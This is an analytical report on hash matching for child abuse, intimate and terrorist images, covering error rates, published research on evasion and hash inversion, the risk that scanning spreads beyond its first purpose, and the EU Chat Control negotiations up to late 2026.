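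Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse. In 2023 the share was about 50%, based on the 89,336 relevant reports given in a parliamentary paper, Bundestag (2025).

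NCMEC's reports cover grooming and new images as well as hash matches, and the BKA's total doesn't separate them, so the other 48% isn't the error rate of hash matching. Platforms report what appears illegal under American law, so a match can be correct even if the picture is lawful in Germany. Sweden also told the Commission that not all the reports it receives describe crimes under Swedish law. The difference between a wrong match and a correct match of a lawful picture may matter little to the person reported, because a platform can suspend their account in either case.

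Even fewer reports lead to an investigation. The BKA passed cases to state authorities about 16,000 times in 2024, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. Danish police opened 2,474 cases from 7,556 reports in 2022 and 2,097 cases from 10,918 reports in 2024. Reports rose by 44% over that period, while cases fell by 15%. These ratios don't measure errors either, because several reports can concern one person, and police may lack the information or staff to pursue a genuine report.

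In some cases the image is illegal but the suspect is innocent. Wilde reports that the North Rhine-Westphalia prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because someone had hijacked the accounts and used them to post abuse material. Even a perfect hash function would have flagged those posts. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it. The unit has 13 prosecutors for this work, and they completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025.

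After the EU's legal basis for scanning lapsed in April 2026, the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month, according to Meister's netzpolitik.org article *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026).

### How many flags a person should see

For intimate images, Ofcom sets no fixed share of matches that people must review. A platform should weigh its confidence in the system, the harm to the person depicted and the harm a wrong match could do to the uploader. That harm includes lost income, which matters to adult performers whose lawful videos a system might flag. Ofcom also wants moderators to recheck samples of past decisions, to find faults in the system rather than to settle individual cases.

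The guidance allows a platform to use software for a check that moderators usually do, which is determining whether a picture is intimate after the first match with an unverified hash. A nudity classifier could catch a hash that somebody made from a holiday photograph. But it would be a poor check on a false match between two nude pictures, because it would find nudity in both.

Whether people can review every match depends heavily on the matching threshold. In the last section's example, a platform compares ten million face pictures a week with a PhotoDNA list of two million hashes. At a threshold of 150, it would have about 1,760 matches a week to review, which would take 15 hours at 30 seconds each. At 175, it would have about 33,800, enough work for seven full-time moderators.

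Ofcom accepts less human review when a platform has high confidence in its matches and review might delay a takedown. The 48-hour limit on removal requests in the United States, and the similar one planned in Britain, also encourage platforms to review less. A platform that misses the deadline risks a penalty, while one that removes a lawful picture by mistake will usually face only a complaint. A small company with a long queue may therefore remove everything that matches and rely on appeals to correct mistakes.

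A platform can avoid much of this conflict by hiding a flagged picture until a moderator has looked at it. This protects the victim during the wait, and an innocent uploader gets the post back after a short delay. Ofcom asks platforms to consider how promptly they can reverse an action. Suspending an account or withholding a performer's earnings does more damage than hiding one post, so it makes sense to wait for a person's decision before doing either. Hiding works only if moderators clear the queue, because a post that nobody reviews stays hidden and is in effect removed.

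### The predicted flood

For known images, the evidence supports the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's reply that the predicted flood of false accusations never came. The researchers' 2023 letter had predicted millions of errors a day from one provider. Meta removed about 4,100 items a day in 2024 in the threads it reported on, including wrong removals. Its reviewers audit only daily samples, so they are unlikely to have rejected a large number of matches that this figure leaves out. But the letter's estimate also covered software that looks for new images and grooming, and Meta's figures can't be used to check that part.

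The Centre's assurance that protocols protect innocent people from such mistakes is less convincing. Meta had an alert for faulty entries, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. Google reported the father despite his innocent reason for taking the photographs. Prosecutors did stop the cases against people with hijacked accounts, which is how a protocol should work, but only after those people had been referred.

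The good results also come mainly from lists whose entries analysts have checked. StopNCII's entries are unverified, and its published total leaves out the matches platforms rejected.

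## Evasion, planted matches and leaks from hash lists

The error rates for ordinary pictures apply only when nobody is trying to fool the system. An offender may alter a listed image so that it no longer matches, or alter an innocent one so that it does. Someone who steals a hash list may try to work back from the hashes to the pictures. Researchers have done all three in the laboratory. The effect on a real platform depends mostly on who would try these attacks and on what happens after a match.

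### Why a wider threshold doesn't solve evasion

The best-known evasion result is from *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), in which Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye of Imperial College London tested five perceptual hashes, including PDQ but not PhotoDNA. They could alter more than 99.9% of images enough to escape detection without changing what the images showed.

A platform could respond by raising the threshold, which forces the evader to change the picture more but also flags more innocent pictures. Jain and colleagues estimated how many innocent pictures would be flagged, using a list of 100,000 images and the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017.

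| PDQ threshold | Innocent images flagged per day | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | About 1 million | 0.02% |
| 85 | About 130 million | 3% |
| 90 | About 1.6 billion | 36% |

False matches rise so steeply with the threshold because the distances between unrelated PDQ hashes cluster closely around 128 bits. Even if every bit of a hash were random, a threshold of 90 would wrongly match about one innocent picture in nine against a list of this length, and the rate for real photographs is higher. Even at 90, the researchers could get 73% of images past PDQ with changes too small to notice. Evasion is much easier at Meta's recommended threshold of 31, because a smaller change to the hash is enough to avoid a match.

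Adding altered copies to the list wouldn't help much, because one image can be altered in many ways that avoid a match, and the resulting hashes are very different. Longer hashes might help, but they also hold more information about the picture, so a leaked list could reveal more.

### What later tests found

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger of these attacks. Madden's team limited how much an attacker could change a picture and the number of attempts, and assumed that the attacker didn't know how the hash worked. Under these limits, at most 1% of 100 images escaped PDQ, compared with up to 28% for NeuralHash and 92% for PhotoDNA.

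The PDQ result overstates how well PDQ resists evasion. Madden and colleagues counted an escape only if at least 30% of the hash had changed, which for PDQ means 77 of its 256 bits. On a platform that uses Meta's threshold, a copy escapes once 32 bits differ. PDQ's code is also public, so a real attacker could see how it computes hashes.

Attackers who know the hash function do much better. Deryck and colleagues worked out a mathematical description that gave the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images, and used it to evade detection almost every time. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that informed attackers succeeded 98.6% of the time on average against eight hashes built on neural networks.

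Sun and colleagues also propose a defence, DualShield, which cut that rate to 11.8%. It compares many slightly varied versions of the two pictures and takes the majority verdict. It also makes small protective changes to a picture before its owner publishes it, but these are little use against intimate image abuse, where the abuser publishes the picture. Without these changes, informed attackers still succeeded 43.8% of the time. The repeated comparisons also need the listed picture itself, or many hashes of it, and StopNCII never receives the picture.

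DualShield also made some hashes worse at matching routinely edited copies. One went from missing 0.5% of them to missing 23.6%. Another hash, designed to give a mathematical guarantee against small alterations, matched every pair of unrelated pictures with or without DualShield, so its perfect score against evasion with the defence in place means little.

### Who tries to evade

These laboratory tests establish what a skilled person can do to a hash, but not how often anyone does it on a real platform.

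Despite the research on attacks, matching still works best against casual reposters, who save a picture and upload it again without thinking about hashes. The service may compress or shrink the file, but Steinebach found that PhotoDNA still works well after common processing of this kind.

Cropping a picture or adding a caption can prevent a match even when the person isn't trying to evade detection. A small caption changes one part of the layout, as the logo did in the 25-bit example, so the hash may stay within the threshold. PDQ and PhotoDNA both handle crops poorly. In tests by Sun and colleagues, neural-network hashes without the defence missed less than 1% of copies after ordinary edits, including crops and rotations.

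Their test for false matches was too coarse to show that a platform could use these hashes. A rate that rounds to 0.0% could still be one false match in 5,000 pairs, which would produce 400 false matches for every upload checked against StopNCII's 2 million images. For now, a platform can add the cropped version's hash to its list when someone reports it. People who pass that version on are casual reposters, so one new hash catches most of their reposts.

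An organised distributor has the motive and the time to evade a hash list. Matching will probably miss his altered copies until somebody reports one, and he can then make another. But most people who repost an altered copy won't alter it again, so adding its hash to the list still limits how far it spreads. Platforms need other evidence, such as user reports and account records, to act against the distributor.

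A person who shares images in an end-to-end encrypted chat doesn't need to evade hash matching, because the company can't match the images on its server. The IWF argues in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* that stopping uploads is the key to preventing the spread of child sexual abuse images. Checking images on the phone would catch casual sharers. But this is the most intrusive form of scanning and also the easiest to evade, because it would give the most determined offenders a copy of the hash function to study, the situation Jain and colleagues tested.

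### Planted matches

A planted match is an innocent-looking picture that somebody has altered so that its hash matches that of a listed image. Abelson and colleagues warn that an attacker could send such pictures to a victim to get them reported, or send out so many that reviewers can't keep up. Deryck and colleagues produced planted matches for PhotoDNA with success rates close to 100%. When Madden and colleagues tested attacks by someone who didn't know the hash function, no picture came close enough to its target.

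A reviewer who opens a planted match sees a harmless picture and can dismiss it. This protects people only if someone reviews the file, and platforms send many reports of child abuse material without review. Review also can't expose a frame-up that uses real abuse images. Abelson and colleagues note that people already harass journalists this way, and the hijackers in Wilde's account of cases in North Rhine-Westphalia also posted real material. Planted matches therefore add less danger than the laboratory success rates suggest, as long as someone looks at the picture. Review works less well for intimate images, because reviewers can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented.

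Apple's secret second hash would have made planting harder. An attacker with only the first hash function could alter a picture until it matched, but the picture would usually fail the second hash, which he couldn't test against.

Requiring a picture to match under two hashes makes planting a match harder but evasion easier, because an evader has to escape only one. Accepting a match under either hash has the opposite effect. Apple required both, which protects the accused. A platform could send pictures to moderators when either hash matches and require both to match before suspending an account. Accepting either match won't stop every evader, because changes that defeat one hash often defeat others too, according to Abelson and colleagues.

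### False entries

A list can also contain the wrong pictures. Very few people are allowed to look at the images behind a CSAM list, and StopNCII's staff never see the images behind theirs. A lawful photograph or a political picture could therefore stay on either list for a long time, and the software would correctly find every copy of it. Abelson and colleagues add that someone who tampers with the material sent to a list's curators could keep abusive images off the list, which users would be even less likely to notice.

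| Safeguard | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Two organisations under different governments must supply each hash | Entries from one corrupt or careless organisation | Entries that both organisations supply |
| A published fingerprint of the whole list | Secret changes, or a special list for one person | A wrong entry that everybody's copy contains |
| An outside audit of the source images | Entries with no abusive image behind them | An abusive image altered to share a lawful picture's hash |
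| A minimum number of matches per account | Reports caused by one wrong entry | Several wrong entries that match the same person's pictures |
| Human review of every match | Political and everyday pictures | Lawful nudes that somebody listed falsely |
| Human review of the first match only | Entries whose first match is plainly harmless | Entries that look sound the first time |

For CSAM, Abelson and colleagues say governments would have to give auditors a legal safe haven, as many already do for the people who curate the lists. The auditors should also be willing to challenge the entries on a list, not just count them.

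Ofcom's measure asks for human review of the first match with an unverified hash. This catches some false entries, such as a protest photograph, which a moderator will recognise as a mistake. But if somebody has listed an adult performer's lawful picture out of spite, the moderator sees a nude that someone has reported and will probably confirm the match. The platform may then remove later copies without reviewing them.

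The check also covers only one of the many pictures a hash can match. If the first match is an abusive image, the moderator will rightly approve the entry, but a lawful picture that falls within the threshold a month later may get no review. The check applies only to unverified hashes, so it wouldn't necessarily catch an entry like the Colombian police cartoon, which a human reviewer had added. Rechecking samples of later matches, as Ofcom also suggests, would catch some of these errors.

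### Recovering pictures from hashes

Some hashes can reveal what the original image looked like, although services for victims tell them that a hash can't be turned back into a picture. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, recovered approximate images of celebrities' faces from four kinds of hash, including the PDQ hashes that NCMEC's Take It Down service uses. Many of the images showed the right hair colour and face shape, and some of the background. Deryck and colleagues recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA hashes, which contradicts the designers' claim that the function is irreversible.

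A PDQ hash is only 32 bytes long, too short to contain a detailed photograph, so software that produces a realistic face from one must fill in most of the detail from what such pictures usually look like. Hawkes and colleagues scored their results by how many hash bits the recovered image shared with the original. Images recovered from PDQ hashes and scored with PDQ averaged 54.8%. Two unrelated pictures share about half their PDQ bits by chance, so on this measure the average recovered image was only slightly closer to the original than a random photograph would be. This weakens their argument that even a score of 50% means recovering half of the image's features. Images recovered from the longer PhotoDNA hashes scored 61.3%.

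Madden and colleagues had some success recovering faces and handwritten digits, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and failed with more varied pictures. They couldn't recognise the original person from the recovered faces, although the researcher who decoded PhotoDNA hashes into thumbnails had claimed that the thumbnails can identify someone whose face fills the picture. Nobody in these studies tested intimate photographs. Hawkes and colleagues expect whole bodies to work as well as faces, but left testing that for later research.

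Even if no one could reconstruct the images from a leaked hash list, an abuser who still has the picture could calculate its hash and check the list for it. If he found a match, he would learn that his victim has probably reported the picture.

Hawkes and colleagues advise people to submit a picture only if it is already online or they have serious reasons to think it will soon appear on a participating platform. This is reasonable for someone who faces no particular threat. It shouldn't put off a teenager who is being blackmailed, since a blurry likeness in a stolen database is much less dangerous than the photograph itself. But people can weigh this risk only if the service tells them about it. The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice in late 2023 to say that its assurance was wrong. When they published, they had received no reply and the website hadn't changed.

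Their proposed remedy is private set intersection, the technique behind Apple's plan. A platform would learn only those of the victim's hashes that match something it already stores. NCMEC could do part of the computing as a third party. The technique is hard to apply here because a victim has a handful of hashes and a large platform has billions. In 2024 the researchers knew of no protocol that suited this arrangement and planned to design one. Standard versions also find only identical hashes, so finding a resized copy whose PDQ hash differed by ten bits would require a more complicated protocol. The platform would also have to repeat the comparison for new uploads to block new copies.

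Madden and colleagues suggest flipping some of a hash's bits at random, and found that flipping a tenth of them made the images recovered from the hash quite different from the originals. For PDQ, this would use up most of Meta's recommended matching limit of 31 bits. A resized copy that normally differs by 10 bits would differ by about 34 on average, just over the limit. Victims would gain privacy but lose much of the protection they submitted the hash for.

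### Secret algorithms and public tests

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that the designs of many widely used hashes remain proprietary. Jain and colleagues cite Dolhansky and Ferrer, who studied planted matches and concluded that the algorithms should stay secret. Tests by Madden and colleagues support that view, because their attacker didn't know the hash function and the planted matches failed.

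Hash algorithms are hard to keep secret. PhotoDNA's code leaked. Outsiders extracted NeuralHash in about two weeks and, once its code was public, made planted matches in less than 48 hours. Secrecy can only delay attackers when the algorithm runs on users' devices. It protects better on a server, where someone who posts a picture sees only whether it stays up.

Secrecy also kept PhotoDNA's weaknesses from the people who rely on it. The system had been in use for well over a decade before Deryck and colleagues published their description. The news site CyberInsider reported that the researchers had told Microsoft in advance and that the company confirmed at least some of the attacks affect the version in use. The researchers withheld some details for safety. Independent researchers could examine other hashes in the same way, under agreements that let them publish error rates and consequences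 but not working attacks.

Testing a hash function matters most before a list grows, because an operator may be unable to move its database from an insecure function to a better one (*Media Integrity and Authentication*, 2026). NCMEC and the IWF can legally keep the abuse images they have collected and hash them again. StopNCII has no pictures to hash, so it would have to ask victims to submit theirs again, and some will have deleted the file.

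## Whether scanning spreads beyond its first purpose

Critics warn that a system built to find one kind of material will later search for others, which they call function creep or scope creep. They usually state the warning in a form that can't be tested, with no date and no definition of what would count as a change. Testing it requires a description of what a scanning system does, and is allowed to do, on the day it starts. The system can go beyond that description in four ways.

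| What grows | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of content | A list of child abuse images | The same system also looks for pirated films |
| Places searched | Messages | Messages and private cloud storage |
| Methods | Matching known images | Classifiers that look for new ones |
| Users of the data | A child-protection charity and the police unit for such cases | Other police units or intelligence services |

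What a service scans for and how it scans can change separately. A service might look only for child abuse images for twenty years and still move from checking files against a list of known images to running a classifier on every family photograph.

A legislature can also extend a scanning system openly, by voting to add a category of material. Such a vote is not evidence of abuse. But critics also predict that a scanner, once it exists, will be used more widely, and a lawful extension supports that prediction as much as a secret one does. It is harder to judge whether the existing system made the extension easier, because that requires a guess about what would have happened without it.

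### From copyright to intimate images

Large platforms matched uploads against copyrighted works before they matched them against child abuse images. In October 2007 YouTube began comparing uploads with reference files from copyright owners, in the system now called Content ID. PhotoDNA, which detects known child abuse images, followed in 2009. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list of hashes of terrorist images and videos. Facebook began blocking repeat uploads of reported intimate images in 2017, and StopNCII opened in December 2021. In Britain, Ofcom's codes recommended matching for CSAM from March 2025 and for intimate images from September 2026.

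The practice of matching has therefore widened from one category to four in ten years, but that doesn't mean any one list has widened. Each category has its own list and its own rules for entries, and a hash on StopNCII's list can't cause a report to NCMEC. The software has spread between categories, as when StopNCII added PhotoDNA because many platforms already used it. Most people would welcome that extension, so growth alone is a weak objection to matching.

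The clearest case of one system taking on a second purpose involved web addresses instead of hashes. In 2004 the British internet provider BT introduced a filter, known as Cleanfeed, to block pages on the IWF's list of child abuse material. Film studios later asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. In 2011 the judge ordered BT to use Cleanfeed for this, partly because BT would only have to apply technology it already used for another purpose.

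This meets the hardest part of the test, because the judge treated the existing filter as a reason to grant the order. The court also made its decision openly, against a site that was breaking the law.

### Lists and political content

Documented cases of political matching differ from what critics of child-protection lists fear. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed in 2019 that the Chinese app WeChat compares pictures in chats with a list of MD5 hashes of politically sensitive images. When WeChat's software classifies a new picture as sensitive, it adds the picture's hash to the list and blocks later copies. In 2020 the group found that WeChat also used pictures sent between accounts registered outside China to build this list. The list served censorship from the beginning, so it isn't an example of scanning that spread beyond its first purpose, but it shows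 that server-side matching works well for political censorship.

In Finland the police keep a secret list of child abuse websites for internet providers to block. In 2008 they added the site of Matti Nikki, a campaigner against the list who had published some of the addresses on it. The police said his site linked to abuse material, and Finland's highest administrative court upheld the block in 2013.

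Green Dam, the Chinese filter described earlier, is the closest case to what people fear about scanning on phones. The cartoon of Colombian police in Meta's bank was also political, but a reviewer added it by mistake.

None of these cases, nor the main examples that Abelson and colleagues give, involved the hash lists that NCMEC and the IWF supply to platforms. This is moderately good evidence for the position of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which asked critics to name abuses of PhotoDNA. Many companies have used such lists for years, and their reviewers look at some of the matches, so a protest photograph on a list would have had many chances to be noticed, though a picture that only one person has would have had very few. The record also comes almost entirely from servers, so it is weak evidence about scanners on phones.

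### What the EU drafts would have searched for

The EU's draft regulation on child sexual abuse, often called "Chat Control", is the longest recent test of whether a scanning law spreads beyond its first purpose. The European Commission proposed it on 11 May 2022. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the text, and by early December 2026 they had not.

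Wilde separates the question of whom providers may scan from the question of what they may look for, which legislators have tended to combine. Known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children online to abuse them) are different targets, and a law can be strict about one question and loose about the other. Each row of the table shows how one of the main texts handles both.

| Text | Whose content | What providers look for | Compulsory? |
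|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, May 2022 | Everyone on a service that receives an order | Known images, new images and grooming | Yes |
| Danish drafts, July 2025 | The same, except government and military accounts | Known and new images | Yes |
| Council position, November 2025 | Everyone on services that choose to scan | Known images, new images and grooming | No |
| Parliament's demands, November 2026 | Specific users, with a judge's approval | Known images | Yes |

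In 2023 the European Parliament rejected the Commission's plan to include end-to-end encrypted services. According to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse*, Parliament kept compulsory detection, but only by court order and for users already known for child sexual abuse offences.

The governments took longer. In July 2025 Denmark held the Council's rotating presidency, which leads its negotiations. Denmark's text of 1 July would have required providers to scan for unknown as well as known images. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on 1 July Text of the European CSA* (2025) objected that this went further than earlier drafts, and took the exemption for government and military accounts as a sign of the security risk. Help Net Security reported that a revision of 24 July limited the scanning to images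 and web addresses, whereas earlier drafts had included text and audio.

Opposition from several governments, including Germany's, made agreement impossible, and Denmark gave up compulsory scanning that autumn. *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) describes the position the Council reached on 26 November. It contained no detection orders but would make permanent the temporary rules that let providers scan voluntarily. Those rules also cover new images and grooming, which providers look for in text. The November position therefore widened what providers could look for, after the July revision had narrowed it, but no longer required them to scan.

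Parliament and the governments then swapped positions on compulsion. *Chat Control is in the final stretch*, by the European digital-rights group EDRi, points out that Parliament, long the defender of privacy in this dispute, wants compulsory scanning, though only where there is reasonable suspicion. The governments would not require scanning but would let companies search everybody. Paulic reports that Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible, preferred Parliament's version.

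### Extensions on the table in 2026

Negotiations among the three institutions, known as trilogues, began on 9 December 2025. By June 2026, some proposed changes matched the four kinds of growth. The Council presidency's progress note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026), records a compromise that would let providers search private content on hosting services as well as messages, which would add a place where scanning is allowed. Negotiators had also provisionally agreed to cover instructions on how to find, groom and abuse children, which would add a category of content, though one close to the original purpose.

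The regulation would create an EU Centre to receive companies' reports and pass them on. Europol, the EU's police agency, asked for wider use of the data before the system existed. According to minutes obtained by the news site Balkan Insight, Europol officials told the Commission in July 2022 that detection would help with other areas of crime too. They also wanted the Centre to pass on every report, because even an innocent picture might be useful one day. Legislators have so far refused this wider use. Under the provisional agreement of 2026, the Centre would neither keep nor forward manifestly unfounded reports, and Europol would get personal data only case by case, on justified requests.

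The sixth trilogue, on 29 September, ended without agreement on scanning private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish campaigner's summary of the Council's own account, this was because the presidency had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders aimed at specific users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

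A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, lists at least nine governments that want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 child abuse videos that Spanish civil society groups had found on TikTok. The example is a good argument for searching public posts but a weak one for searching private messages, since TikTok is mainly used for public videos.

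According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the Irish presidency had reached compromises with Parliament's lead negotiator, Javier Zarzalejos, but the other groups' negotiators would not support them. The presidency then considered bringing in the leaders of the political groups. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, defended Parliament's firmness, arguing that courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance.

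The position on encryption also became less certain in the last days of November. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, describes a leaked proposal by the Irish presidency to drop the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. The June note had already included encrypted communications in the regulation's scope, with a clarification that providers need not decrypt anything. A rule that companies need not scan encrypted messages doesn't stop them from choosing to do so on users' phones. Governments' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next trilogue was due on 8 December.

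### The temporary rules

A temporary regulation permits voluntary scanning until the institutions agree. Companies had already been scanning messages for years when a change in telecoms law took effect in December 2020. According to Scarsini's *Chat Control and the Repercussions of Mandatory Communication Detection*, the change brought online messaging under the EU's rules on confidential communications and so made the existing scanning unlawful. The temporary exception applied from 3 August 2021, and in 2024 the EU extended it to 3 April 2026.

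On 11 March 2026, Parliament backed another extension of the exception, with limits, by 458 votes to 103 with 63 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission's proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*. But negotiations with the Council failed. On 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exception lapsed. The governments brought it back by adopting a position of their own, a step the June note had called unprecedented after such a rejection. Parliament amended that position on 9 July, and the Council gave its final approval on 23 July.

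The result, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, applies until 3 April 2028. By then a temporary exception will have been in place for most of the time since August 2021. The regulation's text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), allows scanning only to find, report and remove online child sexual abuse. It doesn't cover audio. Software may search written messages only for patterns that point to abuse and must not be able to work out what the messages are about. A person must confirm any report of grooming or of a previously unidentified image. Providers must delete the data within 12 months and publish yearly error figures for each technology.

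Parliament also excluded any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend the exclusion to client-side scanning, in which an app checks a picture on the phone before encrypting it. CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the Council accepted this exclusion for the temporary rules only, without committing itself on the permanent law.

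In this case, scanning has not expanded steadily. The content covered has stayed close to child sexual abuse since 2021, and the temporary rules now explicitly exclude encrypted messages. But every extension has kept the permission to use classifiers, and the leaked proposal could reopen the question of scanning on phones. Much of the narrowing came from Parliament's negotiators, so a different majority could reverse it.

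### What stops when scanning stops

Child-protection groups argue that fear of future misuse does harm now. IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), published two days before the April lapse, predicted that reports would fall and that fewer children would be identified and fewer offenders prosecuted as a result. It cited the drop in reports during the 2021 gap. The ten signatories include Aylo, which owns Pornhub, and Cyacomb, which has a commercial interest because it sells detection software. Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, also expressed grave concern in Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

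The 2026 lapse of the ePrivacy derogation was a poor test of this because much of the scanning continued. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced on 4 April that they would keep scanning. Reports to the German federal police averaged about 17,000 a month in 2024 and stayed above 10,000 a month after the lapse, but the second figure is only a minimum, so it doesn't show how far reports fell.

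Parliament let a permission expire, and four of the largest companies said they would carry on without it. Their aim was to find abused children, which makes the decision easier to defend. But if companies ignore a legal limit for a good purpose, users have less assurance that they would respect it for a worse one.

Defenders of scanning have a stronger case in Britain. Ofcom's measure on intimate images extended scanning to a new category, but only for public content. Ofcom did this openly, and anyone who thinks it goes too far can challenge it. For the critics' prediction to come true in full, a later government would also have to extend the measure to private messages or change what the hash lists are for.

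### Safeguards on purpose

A purpose limit in a statute, such as the "sole purpose" condition in the temporary EU rules, works best against open pressure. A judge could hardly repeat the Newzbin2 order if the law allowed companies to use the system only to detect child sexual abuse. The limit also gives a company a legal reason to refuse a police request. But it can't bind a later legislature, and it doesn't stop somebody from secretly adding a picture to the list.

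Outside audits are a safeguard against secret changes to hash lists. Under the provisional EU agreement, the Centre would keep logs of its data processing and have a Fundamental Rights Officer, and Parliament would name a non-voting independent expert to its management board. These arrangements could expose misuse inside the Centre, but would not by themselves cover lists that companies build. The temporary rules let a provider make its own hashes from material it has reliably identified. To check that scanning keeps to its purpose, an auditor would have to sample those lists too, look at the pictures behind the hashes and publish how many fell outside the permitted category.

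Requiring several independent organisations to supply each hash, as Apple planned, stops one government from adding a political picture through a single list-keeper. Under the EU plan, by contrast, the Centre would maintain a central database of verified material, which is easier to audit but gives anyone who wants to corrupt it a single target. Platforms could reduce that risk by acting only on hashes that an organisation outside the EU also lists, but they would then miss images that only the Centre has listed. StopNCII's hashes mostly have a single source, so they need to be protected by limiting their use instead, and should never lead to a police report or a search of private messages.

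An expiry date forces legislators to justify a system again. When the governments agreed to make voluntary scanning permanent, the Netherlands welcomed the end of compulsory detection but, in a statement published by the Council of the EU, raised the question of how permanence would affect this reassessment. The March 2026 vote showed that an expiry date can have consequences, and the four companies' April announcement showed how much those consequences depend on enforcement. Regular expiry also harms children if reports fall each time the institutions miss a deadline.

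None of these safeguards prevents a shift from matching against lists to using classifiers for the same purpose. Wilde therefore proposes separate legal rules for the two methods. The Commission's draft set different conditions for known images, new images and grooming according to how intrusive each search was, but it applied one standard of reliability to all three. Under Wilde's plan, providers that match against a list would measure how well the matching performs on ordinary, unfiltered traffic and publish the results periodically. An order to look for new material would need a validation plan, registered before deployment, that specified who would determine which images were abusive, how and when they would do so, and against what baseline.

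Wilde doubts that anyone could complete such a plan, because there is no representative sample of undiscovered images. Even so, under the requirement a company could no longer add a classifier to an approved hash-matching system as if it were a software update.

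## Matching for propaganda, scams and gene orders

Matching works well when the same item keeps reappearing, when a copy is harmful wherever it appears, and when someone can keep a list that others have reason to trust. Proposals to extend matching to a new harm usually rest on how serious the harm is, but a serious harm can fail to meet these conditions.

Known child abuse images pass all three tests. Offenders recirculate the same pictures for years, no caption makes it acceptable to post one, and analysts can look at each picture before they list it. IWF's *All-time hash data* lists 3,224,085 unique hashes, many with a record of the type of sexual activity shown. In 2025, 54 members subscribed to the list. Terrorist propaganda, scam advertisements and orders for synthetic genes fit the tests less well.

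### Terrorist and extremist material

The shared list of terrorist content that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced in 2016 now belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that those four companies founded. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the list works. When a member company finds terrorist or violent extremist material on its service, it calculates a hash and, if the item meets GIFCT's criteria, adds the hash to the list with labels. Other members compare their users' uploads with the list. Each company decides what to do about a match under its own rules, so a match does not automatically lead to removal.

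At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 PDFs). Each item has about six hashes on average, probably because members list altered copies separately and use more than one hash function.

Hash matching suits recordings of attacks because people upload the same footage many times. In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of which it blocked at upload. It also found more than 800 visually distinct versions, years before generative AI made altering a video easy. GIFCT's database now holds 90,772 hashes with the Christchurch label, out of roughly 300,000 that members have tied to particular attacks.

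AI-made variants differ in how hard they are to match. If a propagandist uses AI to dub an old video into another language, the frames stay the same, so a perceptual hash of them should still match. If they use AI to redraw the footage in the style of a video game, the frames change, and the new version probably needs its own entry. A newly generated poster matches nothing until a GIFCT member finds it and adds it to the database. GIFCT's labels describe what an item does, such as glorifying an attack, so a generated poster can qualify as easily as a photograph. The labels don't record whether an item was generated, so outsiders can't tell how many generated items the database holds. Generated speech and songs are another gap, and GIFCT plans to explore audio analysis with its members in 2026.

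### When the same footage is evidence

Context is a bigger problem when matching terrorist material, because the same footage can have legitimate uses. A television report may show part of an attacker's video, and a human-rights group may archive a film of an execution to help identify the killers. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli that relied partly on videos of killings posted on social media. An archive copy with the same frames as the propagandist's upload has nearly the same hash, so changing the match threshold will not separate them.

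The labels suggest this problem affects much of the database. Behavioural labels cover 92% of the hashes. Of those labelled hashes, about 76% concern the glorification of terrorist acts and 16% graphic violence. Whether a video glorifies an attack often depends on who posted it and what they wrote beside it, but a hash does not record this information.

GIFCT deals with this by leaving the decision to the company that finds the match, and its diagram of the process includes human review. This works if the reviewer sees the whole post, including the caption and account name, and has time to read it. However, each member chooses how to use the database, so human review is not guaranteed.

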